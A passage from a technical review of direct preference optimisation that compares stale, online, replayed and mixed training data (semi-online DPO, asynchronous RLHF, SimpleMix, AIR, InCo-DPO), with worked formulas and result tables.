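Every run that refreshed its samples did much better than offline DPO, but shortening the interval further brought no consistent gain. On Math500, the run with samples up to 99 updates old scored 0.2 points more than the fully online run. On AlpacaEval, $s=5$ came last of the three refreshed DPO runs with this judge but first with GPT-4o, which gave 59.4% at $s=10$, 60.7% at $s=5$ and 60.1% at $s=1$. The scores did not fall steadily as $s$ grew, as they should have if delays of this size did much harm.

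One measurement does show such a fall. On Arena-Hard, another set of chat prompts, the scores with GPT-4o as judge were 50.4 at $s=1$, 49.8 at $s=5$ and 43.0 at $s=10$, with confidence intervals of about two points either way. With the older GPT-4 as judge, the same comparison showed no such trend.

The standard errors also don't show how much the scores would change if someone repeated the training, which is needed to compare intervals. The 1.6 for Math500 is probably the spread between single passes, because an average over 50 independent passes through 500 problems cannot have a standard error above about 0.3 points. Whether it is that spread or the standard error of the average, it reflects variation in the sampled answers.

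The chat results also leave a wide gap between the longest interval, 10 updates, and offline training, where samples are up to 1,499 updates old. Lanchantin and colleagues tried $s=100$ on chat but found it too unstable with their settings. One pass through the 1,000 prompts takes about 32 updates, so at $s=100$ the same weights would have answered every prompt about three times before the next copy.

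Most importantly for anyone with an existing dataset, this design replaces old data instead of mixing it with new data. The trainer uses each batch of pairs as it arrives, then moves on to the next. The results suggest that a response can still be useful when it is dozens of updates old, but they do not show what happens when a batch also contains pairs that another model wrote a year earlier.

### A fixed or a moving reference model

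The chat runs all kept the starting checkpoint as the reference model, so they differed mainly in synchronisation interval. In the mathematics runs, the semi-online and online versions also replaced the reference model at every synchronisation, while the offline version kept it fixed. The gain from 53.7% to 58.9% on Math500 therefore comes from both fresher samples and an updated reference model, so the chat results are clearer evidence that old samples hurt performance.

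Moving the reference model weakens the link to the starting checkpoint. Suppose that each interval lasted long enough to reach the optimal policy for its own reference model. The first interval would multiply each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to normalisation. The second interval would multiply the result by the same factor again, and after $K$ intervals the policy would be

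$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{K\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting checkpoint. This is the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/K$. Ten intervals at $\beta=0.1$ would have the same effect as a single run at $\beta=0.01$. Real intervals stop well short of the optimum, so the penalty weakens more slowly than this, but it does weaken.

At $s=1$ the consequence is more drastic. If the system copies the policy to the reference model before every update, the two models are identical whenever the trainer computes the loss. All the implicit rewards are then zero, and each pair has a gradient weight of 0.5 however well or badly the policy orders it. The DPO gradient reduces to

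$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)$$

averaged over the batch. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight in offline training, their model's summaries degenerated into a repeated word, yet online DPO with a moving reference model reached 58.7% on Math500. Fresh sampling probably explains much of the difference. A fixed dataset keeps lowering the probability of the same rejected responses long after the policy has stopped writing them. When the policy supplies the pairs, a response that has become improbable rarely comes up again.

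### Where training became unstable

When online DPO was used on mathematics with a fixed reference model, responses became extremely short, and the validation reward fell with their length. Lanchantin and colleagues observed that the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones at the start of training. They suspect that the collapse happened partly because response lengths clustered around one very short and one very long value. Fresh sampling can reinforce a shift toward shorter answers, because a policy that has learned to write them also generates the responses for the next comparison. Faster training made the collapse more likely. When the reference model was updated along with the policy and training stayed stable, responses gradually became longer.

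On chat, responses grew longer because the reward model gives long responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose the final checkpoint using a reward adjusted for length.

The samples also became less varied. In mathematics, the average entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one dominates, fell substantially in every run except the offline one. Entropy may have fallen there too, but it was measured on newly written responses, and in the offline run the starting model wrote all of them. A penalty on low entropy did not reliably solve the problem. The loss of variety limits what frequent sampling can achieve, because the judge has little to compare when the policy writes nearly the same answer every time, and the trainer has to skip any mathematics problem whose answers are all right or all wrong.

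Some DPO runs diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of its recent size, so when gradients are close to zero, a very small epsilon can turn noise into full-sized updates. The mathematics runs used $10^{-4}$ and the chat runs $10^{-8}$. A larger epsilon slows learning, but a higher learning rate can offset this. They also tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one to make fuller use of each batch of samples, but this did not noticeably improve the results.

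### Training while the sampler is still writing

Developers accept older samples mainly to save time. When the interval between weight copies is long, the sampler can answer all the interval's prompts in parallel while the trainer works. Lambert points out that one slow answer can hold up a whole batch in a synchronised system, and that longer intervals would make it easier to spread training across several data centres. The difficulty is keeping training stable and the learning signal useful.

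Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, run sampling and training on different processors, so the trainer can work on one batch while the sampler generates the next. Each can also use specialised software. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they found that a generation library produced responses 12 times as fast as a standard training library.

Before building this system, they tested how much delay different losses tolerate. The sampler generated $N$ mini-batches at once, a reward model scored them, and the trainer took one update on each, so $N$ plays the same role as $s$. The task was again summarising Reddit posts, with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model as the policy. A separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true preferences. It was used to label the data for the smaller reward model used in training and to compare the policy's summaries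 with human-written ones. Each run lasted 256 updates, so $N=64$ allowed four rounds of sampling.

Noukhovitch and colleagues began with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used for RLHF. Its win rate fell as $N$ grew, although $N=1$ and $N=2$ gave similar results. When they plotted win rate against divergence from the starting model, the runs for all values of $N$ lay on roughly the same curve, but those with older data had not moved as far along it. The older data seems to have slowed PPO without increasing the divergence needed for each gain in win rate, so longer training might recover some of the lost win rate.

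Online DPO tolerated the delay better than PPO. PPO was best when fully on-policy, but at $N=4$ online DPO reached a higher win rate with less divergence, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, also deteriorated quickly. Because online DPO uses two responses per prompt while PPO and RLOO use one, Noukhovitch and colleagues added a control that sampled two and fine-tuned on the better one. Its performance also deteriorated with the delay, so they attribute DPO's robustness to the contrast between a chosen and a rejected response.

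Larger policies were also more robust. With 410 million parameters, the runs at $N=16$ and $N=32$ ended far from the best result, whereas with 2.8 billion parameters even $N=64$ ended close to it. A larger reward model did not improve robustness. Policy size may partly explain why the 8-billion-parameter model of Lanchantin and colleagues tolerated $s=100$ on mathematics. However, the two experiments also differ in task, length and settings, and the same number of updates can change one model much more than another.

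In the real asynchronous system, where the delay is about one update, quality did not suffer:

| Task and model | Measure | Synchronous online DPO | Asynchronous online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate against human-written responses | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| | Computing time | 100% | 62% |
| School mathematics, Rho 1B | Correct answers | 52.2% | 52.6% |
| | Computing time | 218 minutes | 129 minutes |

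These results support a short delay, but they do not test whether a chat model could train on samples 64 updates old. Sampling and training can also overlap without any delay in the data. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) runs them as a pipeline and includes a proof that training stays strictly on-policy.

Where sampling was the bottleneck, Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried reusing each mini-batch for several updates. The 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter models then achieved a higher win rate with the same number of samples, but they diverged further from the starting model to reach a given win rate.

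### Keeping pairs after their first use

A replay buffer extends reuse by storing samples from earlier stages of training so that the trainer can draw them again. The method comes from older reinforcement learning systems, and the trainer has to decide when a sample is too old.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, tested this for a version of DPO that trains two small language models to work together. On programming tasks, for instance, one model writes a helper function and the other writes the main function that calls it. The loss treats their combined output as a single response. In each iteration, the current models and a comparator, by default a copy of them, produce rival solutions, and a known scoring rule is used to pick the better one. The procedure keeps the four pairs, out of 20 labelled, whose winners score highest.

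In the main comparison, each method collects 80 labelled pairs and keeps 16. The offline version collects them all before training. The other two collect them over four iterations; one treats all kept pairs equally, and the other gives older pairs less weight.

| Pairs used for DPO | Summaries, score | Programming, tests passed | Function calls, correct | Travel plans, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
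| None (untrained models) | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| All from the untrained models | 87.1 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 46.8 |
| From four iterations, equal weight | 88.7 | 58.5 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| From four iterations, older pairs discounted | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |

Results on programming and function calls got worse when all pairs were collected before training, and improved when pairs were collected during training. Discounting the older pairs then added 0.3 points on each, which is negligible with test sets of 16 programming problems and 40 function-call requests. Summaries were the only task where discounting helped more than collecting pairs in stages.

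The programming result also illustrates the coverage problem. The untrained models almost never wrote cooperative solutions, so the judge rarely saw any. Offline training led to one model doing all the work while the other stayed idle, and Liu and colleagues found that more offline pairs did not fix this.

A second test isolates age more directly by training only on pairs collected $k$ iterations earlier. On programming and function calls, performance fell as $k$ increased. On summaries, age made no clear difference. Liu and colleagues attribute this to fast learning, which meant that even the early datasets contained many good responses. On travel plans, DPO did better with older pairs. Training had collapsed partway through, so the later models wrote worse plans than the earlier ones.

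The reversal suggests that older pairs appear worse partly because of the quality of their responses. An older pair differs from a new one because its sampler assigned different probabilities and was usually a weaker model. When the later model was the weaker one, older pairs became the better choice. The test cannot separate the two effects, because that would require old and new pairs of equal quality, and this procedure selects the highest-scoring pairs at every stage. In the travel results, every version of DPO in the table scored well below the untrained models, so starting with old pairs only made the decline smaller.

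The discount multiplies a pair's weight by a constant $\lambda$ for each iteration of age. For DPO, the best value lay between 0 and 0.2 on most tasks. At $\lambda=0.2$ with four iterations stored, the newest pairs receive 80% of the total weight, the previous ones 16%, and the two oldest sets together about 4%. When Liu and colleagues used the same pairs to train a reward model, the best values were above 0.5 on all four tasks. They suggest that training a reward model requires examples of many kinds of response, while DPO benefits more from a high concentration of good ones. Pairs too old for DPO may therefore still be worth keeping to train the reward model.

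The experiment used small models and very small datasets, and one iteration does not correspond to a fixed number of updates in another system. The results give some support to favouring recent pairs in DPO, but they don't provide an age limit that a developer could copy.

### Age limits and drift limits

*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) sets more precise limits on replay. The method stores each sampled answer with the number of the training step that produced it and deletes the answer after 10 steps. Every batch contains all the new answers plus half as many stored ones, so replay never displaces fresh data.

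They prefer to limit the age of the answers rather than the size of the buffer, because the same size can allow very different ages. A buffer of 10,000 answers goes back 10 steps if each step adds 1,000, but 20 steps if each adds 500. The number added varies during training because the procedure discards a problem's sampled answers when all are right or all are wrong, since GRPO gets no training signal from them.

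In tests on three sizes of Qwen3 model, replay raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 11.2% to 11.8%, from 15.9% to 16.5% and from 27.8% to 29.4%. The gain for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, is uncertain because its scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. At that size, two simpler schemes that drew the whole batch from a common pool of new and old answers did worse than GRPO without replay. Of the limits Yoo and colleagues tried on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 10 steps worked best. They used the same limit for the other sizes, but a limit measured in steps controls the policy's drift only if each step changes the models by similar amounts.

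A drift limit would measure the change itself. The closest method here is *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), although it slows learning instead of deleting samples. When the sampler lags far behind the policy, a few samples have very large importance ratios and dominate the update. The effective sample size measures this imbalance, and is usually calculated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If nine samples have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 20, it is about 2. Huang and colleagues found that a collapse in the effective sample size reliably predicts noisy updates, so they reduce the learning rate as it falls. They also change the baseline against which the algorithm compares rewards, and report stable training with a lag of 128 steps.

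The ten-step limit does not carry over to DPO, partly because GRPO stores advantages, which go out of date as the policy changes. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, one of them correct, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The correct answer has an advantage of 2.65. If the policy later solves the problem half the time, the same answer in a new group would have an advantage of only 1. The stored value still reflects the earlier success rate, and updating it requires sampling a new group. A DPO label records only that one response beat another, which remains true as long as the judge's standards stay the same.

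GRPO also clips its probability ratio, a safeguard that DPO lacks. Yoo and colleagues store the sampler's probabilities so that the clipping still works on old answers, although they note that this doesn't remove the bias from old data. In DPO, a pair from 1,000 updates ago can have the same effect as a new one. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) and *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) use reinforcement learning methods designed for old data and report results that match or exceed those of on-policy methods, but these methods use different losses.

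A developer could limit the age or drift of DPO samples without changing the loss. An age limit needs only the step at which the sampler generated each pair. A drift limit also needs the sampler's log-probabilities, and its threshold is hard to choose because small changes add up over a long response. The chosen response in the worked example gained 0.05 in log-probability per token, which over 60 tokens made it 20 times as probable. The same change per token over 1,000 tokens would multiply its probability by $e^{50}$, about $5\times10^{21}$. A limit on the whole response would reject it, even though each token's ratio would be only 1.05, well inside the range of 0.8 to 1.28 that Yoo and colleagues allow.

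Even a well-chosen threshold can remove the wrong pairs. In the worked example, the chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less probable, as they should under DPO. A rule that deletes pairs whose probabilities have changed a lot would delete this pair because the policy had learned from it, and keep pairs the policy had not learned from. Measuring drift across the whole buffer avoids that selection, and the developer could use the result to decide when to collect new pairs.

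## Mixing a model's own responses into an existing dataset: SimpleMix

A developer who samples new pairs still has the old ones and must decide how many to keep. The experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues do not settle this. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, tested the simplest option, an equal mix of old and new pairs. They kept the DPO loss and the number of pairs fixed and changed only where the responses came from. Many earlier studies had compared PPO on a model's own samples with DPO on other models' responses, which made it hard to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data.

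Below, a model's own responses are those sampled from the policy or its starting checkpoint, and external responses come from other models or from people.

### Building the blend

The external half comes from UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. Li and Khashabi used two responses per prompt from a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Alpaca-7B.

For the other half, the starting model answers each prompt several times. Li and Khashabi tested two starting models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They sampled at temperature 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9, which limits each choice of token to the most probable ones that together hold 90% of the probability.

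A 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork then scores all the responses, including the external ones. In each set, the highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Relabelling the external pairs means that the same reward model labels both halves of the data.

The trainer draws from the two sources with equal probability and makes one pass through the data with $\beta=0.1$. Li and Khashabi write the training set as the union of the external pairs and the model's own pairs, which implies that both responses in a pair come from the same source. (Their shorthand for the sampler would also allow one response from each.)

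The SimpleMix paper calls the starting model's responses on-policy, and acknowledges that this definition is looser than the usual one in reinforcement learning. By the stricter definition, these responses are off-policy almost from the start, and they become more so as the model changes during training, just as the external responses do. In Guo and colleagues' terms, SimpleMix removes most of the initial shift from half the data but does not reduce the gradual shift.

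The experiment holds the number of pairs constant, so new pairs replace old ones. It does not test adding, say, 30,000 new pairs to 60,000 old ones, which would mean training on a larger dataset for longer.

### Which tasks each source helps

Before testing the blend, Li and Khashabi compared the two sources separately. They had GPT-4o-mini sort the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0 into 16 categories and looked at four of them. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, training on its own pairs instead of external ones changed the length-controlled win rate as follows:

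| Type of prompt | Own pairs compared with external pairs |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.72 points |
| Coding | +7.02 points |
| Creative writing | −2.85 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.29 points |

SimpleMix concludes that the two sources are complementary. A model's own responses help on tasks with right or wrong answers, while external responses help on tasks where people's tastes differ. Response length does not seem to explain this pattern, since the advantage of the model's own pairs did not grow with length.

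The evidence for this division is weak. The 805 prompts are split across 16 categories, an average of about 50 each, and a win rate near 30% on 50 prompts has a standard error of over 6 points. Testing both models on the same prompts gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but the two losses of about 3 points could still be noise. The mathematics and coding results also rely on the preferences of an automatic judge, which can prefer a wrong answer. None of the study's eight other benchmarks is devoted to mathematics or coding.

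*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) provides some support, from experiments that also started from Tulu 3 8B SFT. When they made a tenth of the data on-policy, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, rose from 80.8% to 82.2%.

### The blend against single sources

The main experiment repeats the comparison on HelpSteer2, a second preference dataset, and adds HyPO and DPO-Mix-P, which are more elaborate methods. HyPO uses the current policy's samples only for its KL penalty. DPO-Mix-P samples its pairs from distributions that combine the current policy with the starting model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

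| Training | Tulu, UltraFeedback | Tulu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| External pairs | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| Own pairs | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| HyPO | 18.11 | 18.19 | 27.91 | 27.15 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.25 | 17.75 | 27.79 | 27.11 |
| SimpleMix | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

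Used alone, the two sources score nearly the same in all four columns, and the blend scores highest in each. The blend also takes less compute than the two methods listed just above it, because it needs no sampling during training.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting model. Li and Khashabi report average improvements of 6.03 points over single-source training and 3.05 points over the two elaborate methods. Those figures match the averages for the Tulu model alone. Including the Llama results reduces them to 4.51 and 2.41.

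The table has no error bars. Lanchantin and colleagues give a standard error of 1.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same benchmark, so Llama's 1.5-point gain over external UltraFeedback pairs is inconclusive. The Tulu gains of 5 to 6 points are too large for sampling of the prompts to explain, although repeating the training could still change them. Li and Khashabi describe their error bars only for the comparison by response length. They used bootstrapping, which recalculates a score on random resamples of the test items and does not measure variation between training runs. Differences in set-up also affect the scores. The untrained Llama model scored 24.4% here and 27.3% in Lanchantin and colleagues' evaluation, a gap about twice the size of the 1.5-point gain.

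AlpacaEval and the labelling both rely on an automatic judge. Li and Khashabi acknowledge that models can exploit such judges, which are also biased and sensitive to the format of the prompt, so they add eight benchmarks with fixed answers or checkable instructions. The blend has the best average on these in all four settings, beating the next best method by 0.35 to 1.0 points. On UltraFeedback, the Tulu model lost about 5 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after training on either source alone, but almost nothing after training on the blend. Li and Khashabi do not explain this difference.

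External responses might help simply by adding variety, since one model's answers to a prompt tend to resemble each other. To test this, Li and Khashabi tried to get more varied responses from Llama itself. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%, and prompting the model for a different answer each time lowered it to 21.4%. The reward model scored these responses much lower, at −9.4 or below on average, compared with −3.4 for those in the blend. Adding variety while lowering quality did not help, but the test leaves open whether equally good and more varied responses would.

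### How much to mix, and which old pairs to keep

Li and Khashabi also varied the proportions while keeping the total constant. An even split gave the highest win rate for both starting models. Earlier work on robotics-style reinforcement learning had found that an even split was best and most stable, but here the error bars showed no clear relation between the proportions and the variance.

Pan and colleagues obtained most of a similar gain with far fewer of the model's own responses. When the chosen responses were good, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate, averaged over three training runs, from 34.5% to 39.4%, and making 20% on-policy raised it to 39.2%. When the chosen responses were poor, the same additions raised it from 25.8% to only 27.7% and 27.4%, respectively. The chosen responses have the same average score with and without the addition, so the new responses appear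 to have replaced only rejected ones. Pan and colleagues stopped at 20% because they feared instability beyond it, so they didn't test whether half would have been better.

The two studies used the same starting model, UltraFeedback prompts and reward model, but Pan and colleagues reached 34.5% with no on-policy data, while SimpleMix reached 20.6%. Part of the gap comes from evaluation, since Pan and colleagues measured the untrained model at 12.7% and Li and Khashabi measured it at 8.5%. Much of the rest is probably because Pan and colleagues took the best of several candidates for each prompt, including some from other models, whereas Li and Khashabi used two responses from the original pool. Better external responses may therefore help more than any mix of mediocre ones.

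Li and Khashabi's filtering experiment points the same way. They ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by four criteria, kept the top 10% to 50% and trained Llama on those pairs alone:

- the total reward of the two responses;
- their total log-probability under the starting model;
- the difference between their rewards;
- how dissimilar their texts are, measured from the model's internal representations.

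Total reward worked best at every size except 50%. Mixing the top 40% by reward, about 24,000 pairs, with an equal number of the model's own pairs did better than the unfiltered blend.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the second criterion, which was meant to find pairs close to what the model would write. Ranking by summed log-probability also favours short responses, and averaging over tokens would avoid this bias.

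Ranking pairs by total reward also gives both responses equal weight, but Pan and colleagues found that the chosen response matters more. When the rejected response was always the worst available, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, varying the quality of the rejected one moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%. A developer who wants to discard some old pairs could reasonably rank them by the chosen response alone.

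### One response from each source

SimpleMix mixes pairs, and each pair keeps a single origin. The other option is to mix within a pair, by comparing one of the model's own responses with an external one. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tried this with the same Tulu model. For each prompt they collected four of its responses and four from a pool of open models, had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct score each from 0 to 9, and formed pairs in four ways:

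| Strategy | Candidate pairs for each prompt |
|---|---|
| External only | the 6 pairs among the four external responses |
| Low mix | the 10 pairs among one own and four external responses |
| Middle mix | the 4 pairs of one own response with each external response |
| Own only | the 6 pairs among the model's four responses |

Each strategy contributed four pairs per prompt, with the same distribution of score differences. Averaged over six benchmarks, the middle mix scored highest, 1.38 points above external pairs and 2.56 above the model's own pairs. In a separate experiment that added one improvement at a time, mixing added 0.65 points, about half the gain from the previous step, requiring higher-scoring responses.

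SimpleMix combines purely external pairs with pairs made up purely of the model's own responses, which none of the four strategies does. The result shows that mixing within pairs can beat either source alone, but not which kind of mixing is better.

He and colleagues then kept the half-and-half mix but fixed which source supplied the chosen responses. In one version, every chosen response was the model's own and every rejected one was external; the other version reversed this. The average score over three benchmarks was 29.4 with the original half-and-half mix, 23.4 when the model's own response was always chosen, and 15.9 when the external one was always chosen. The model averages 16.9 before preference training, so always choosing the external response made it worse.

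### A shortcut through writing style

He et al. suggest that the policy may have learned a shortcut. If the preferred response always comes from the same source, the policy can reduce the loss by recognising that source's style, as a classifier would, without learning what makes an answer good. Their experiment does not test this explanation, but the DPO loss would allow such a shortcut.

Suppose that every pair compares one of the model's own responses with an external one, and that the external one wins 80% of the time. A policy that distinguishes the responses only by style minimises its loss by favouring the external one by a margin of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Its average loss is then 0.50, compared with 0.693 at the start of training. With $\beta=0.1$, reaching this margin multiplies the probability of the external style relative to the model's own by $4^{10}$, or about a million. If the external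 response always wins, the loss can approach zero through style alone. If each source wins half the time, style can't reduce the loss.

When both responses in a pair come from the same model, their source gives no clue to which is preferred. This is the case in the half of the SimpleMix dataset that the model generated itself. In the external half, the source may hint at the label, because a response from GPT-4 may be paired with one from Alpaca. In the middle mix, the Tulu model's average score was 6.7 and the other models in the pool averaged about 6.5, so neither the Tulu model nor the others should have won nearly every time.

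A theorem of Pan and colleagues makes the same point more generally. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

DPO trains a model towards any feature that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, whether or not the judge chose them for it. The formula assumes independence, which fails when every pair must contain one response from each source, so it describes the direction of the effect better than its size.

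*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests for the shortcut in safety training. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the policy's starting model wrote every rejected one, a linear classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell close to zero within a few steps. Yet Llama 3.1 8B trained this way gave seriously harmful answers to 56 of 100 harmful requests. When the same model wrote both responses and a reward model picked the winner, the number was 16. The same recipes applied to general prompts made almost no difference on standard knowledge tests.

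This is consistent with the shortcut hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Wang, Chen and colleagues removed some obvious surface differences from a related dataset. The rate of harmful answers was 51% originally, 49% after they equalised average length, 60% after they removed formatting marks and 53% after they matched the responses for relevance. If the policy was exploiting differences in style, they were subtler than these. Wrong labels are another possible cause, since the recipe labels GPT-4o's response as preferred without using a judge.

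Some datasets in which the external response always wins do work well. Pan and colleagues kept a fixed set of excellent chosen responses and sampled the rejected ones from the current policy during training. On UltraFeedback prompts, the win rate rose from 12.7% to 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from plain supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. They show why the two methods should nearly coincide when $\beta$ is small. The gradient weight then stays close to one half, and the rejected responses contribute almost nothing on average, because for samples from the current policy

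$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

The cancellation requires fresh, unselected samples. He et al. took their rejected responses from the starting checkpoint and picked them for their low scores. This may partly explain why their version failed, although the two experiments also used different chosen responses.

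A developer can check for the risk before training by counting how often the preferred response in the mixed pairs comes from each source. If it nearly always comes from one source, adding single-source pairs or selecting a more balanced set would weaken any shortcut.

### Mixing within a single response

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the two sources within a single response. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes the first few tokens (2, 4 or 8 in the experiments), and the policy's starting checkpoint writes the rest. InCo-DPO generates five such responses per prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

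The method assumes that a good opening leads to a good answer. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks the model to describe a specific event. Without a supplied opening, the model declines. Given the opening "A few years ago", it tells a detailed story, which the reward model scores higher, although that doesn't establish that a user should prefer an invented event to a refusal. More generally, the reward for the first 100 tokens of a response had a correlation of 0.81 with the reward for the whole response. Responses shorter than 100 tokens inflate that figure because both rewards are computed on the same text.

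The comparison below covers the three kinds of data for Gemma 2 9B. The consistency score is roughly the average probability the policy assigns to each token, scaled so that the policy's own samples score about 1.

| Who wrote the responses | Average reward | Consistency | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
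| Qwen's opening, continued by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

A few borrowed opening tokens gave most of the gain in reward with almost no loss of consistency with the policy. Openings longer than about 10 tokens added little reward and made the text less consistent. Llama 3 8B Instruct's AlpacaEval score also improved, from 48.1% with its own responses to 50.6%.

Some of the advantage may come from differences in temperature and tuning. The continuations were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and the model's ordinary responses at 0.8. When both used 0.8, the combined responses scored 70.6%, which reduces the gain from 3.5 points to 2.2. Wang, Li and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and opening length for their method, but used settings recommended in earlier work for the baseline.

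The high consistency score can be misleading because it averages over the whole response. Suppose the policy gives each of the first four tokens a 1% probability. In a 400-token response, this lowers the score by less than 5%, but the policy would produce that opening only once in 100 million attempts. It would therefore almost never generate the full response, even though the continuation resembles its own output.

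For DPO, these pairs have an advantage over pairs with one response from each source. Both the chosen and the rejected response begin with Qwen's words and continue with the policy's, so authorship does not predict the label. If the openings are identical, their log-probabilities cancel in the margin, and the loss compares only the continuations.

Wang, Li and colleagues also had Gemma rewrite Qwen's complete responses in its own words. The rewritten responses had rewards as high as the originals but a consistency of only 0.68, and DPO on them scored 68.4% on AlpacaEval, the same as DPO on Gemma's unaided responses. Reward alone therefore did not determine Gemma's score. A Mistral model with much less prior training, however, did better when trained on Qwen's complete responses than on its own.

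## When a model's own responses are the worse training data

Zephyr is another exception, like that Mistral model. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on a model's own pairs with training on external ones. Llama-3 improved three times as much with its own pairs as with external pairs, but Zephyr improved less than half as much. The better source therefore varied with the model, and SimpleMix suggests that it may also vary with the task.

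### Two rounds in four orders

Sun and colleagues started with three models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through RLHF. Zephyr-7B was a version of Mistral-7B with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had no supervised fine-tuning or preference training, so they first fine-tuned it on chat data.

The external pairs came from UltraFeedback. Each paired the response GPT-4 had rated best of four with one of the other three, picked at random. The model generated its own pairs by answering each of the same prompts twice. PairRM labelled both sets, but only the external pairs included a response already selected as good.

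Training took two rounds, each using one kind of pair. At the start of each round, the current checkpoint became the reference model. If the round used pairs of the model's own responses, that checkpoint also generated them. The paper calls these pairs on-policy, although strictly they are on-policy only for the first of roughly 480 updates. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

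| First round | Second round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| External | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| External | External | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| External | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | External | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 gained more from its own pairs at every stage. Zephyr gained more from external pairs at first, but after one round on them, its own pairs added 12.5 points while more external pairs added only 3.0. Zephyr finished 11 points higher when it trained on external pairs first than when it trained on its own first. This may be partly because it was already a better model when it wrote its own pairs. Experiments with WPO, a method for reweighting old pairs, show a similar split between Mistral and Llama models.

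Phi-2 did better with external pairs throughout, but by less than 2 points. At a win rate of 5% on 805 prompts, the standard error is up to 0.8 points, so these results are weak evidence.

### Two stages, and a test with Llama's responses

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the preference injection stage, the policy has learned little about the judge's preferences and seldom generates a response that the judge would rate highly. A pair of its own samples then usually consists of two poor responses, so the policy learns more from a diverse external dataset. In the preference fine-tuning stage, the policy can already generate good responses, and the quality of the pairs matters more than their diversity. On this account, Llama-3 was in the fine-tuning stage from the start, Phi-2 never reached it, and Zephyr reached it after a round of training on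 external pairs.

The stages don't yet explain the results, because Sun and colleagues define each stage by which data works better in it. They needed separate evidence about diversity and quality, so they trained Zephyr on response pairs that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written for the same prompts, and again used PairRM to label them.

| Pairs | Gain for the starting Zephyr | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
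|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Written by Llama-3 | +5.4 | +8.6 |
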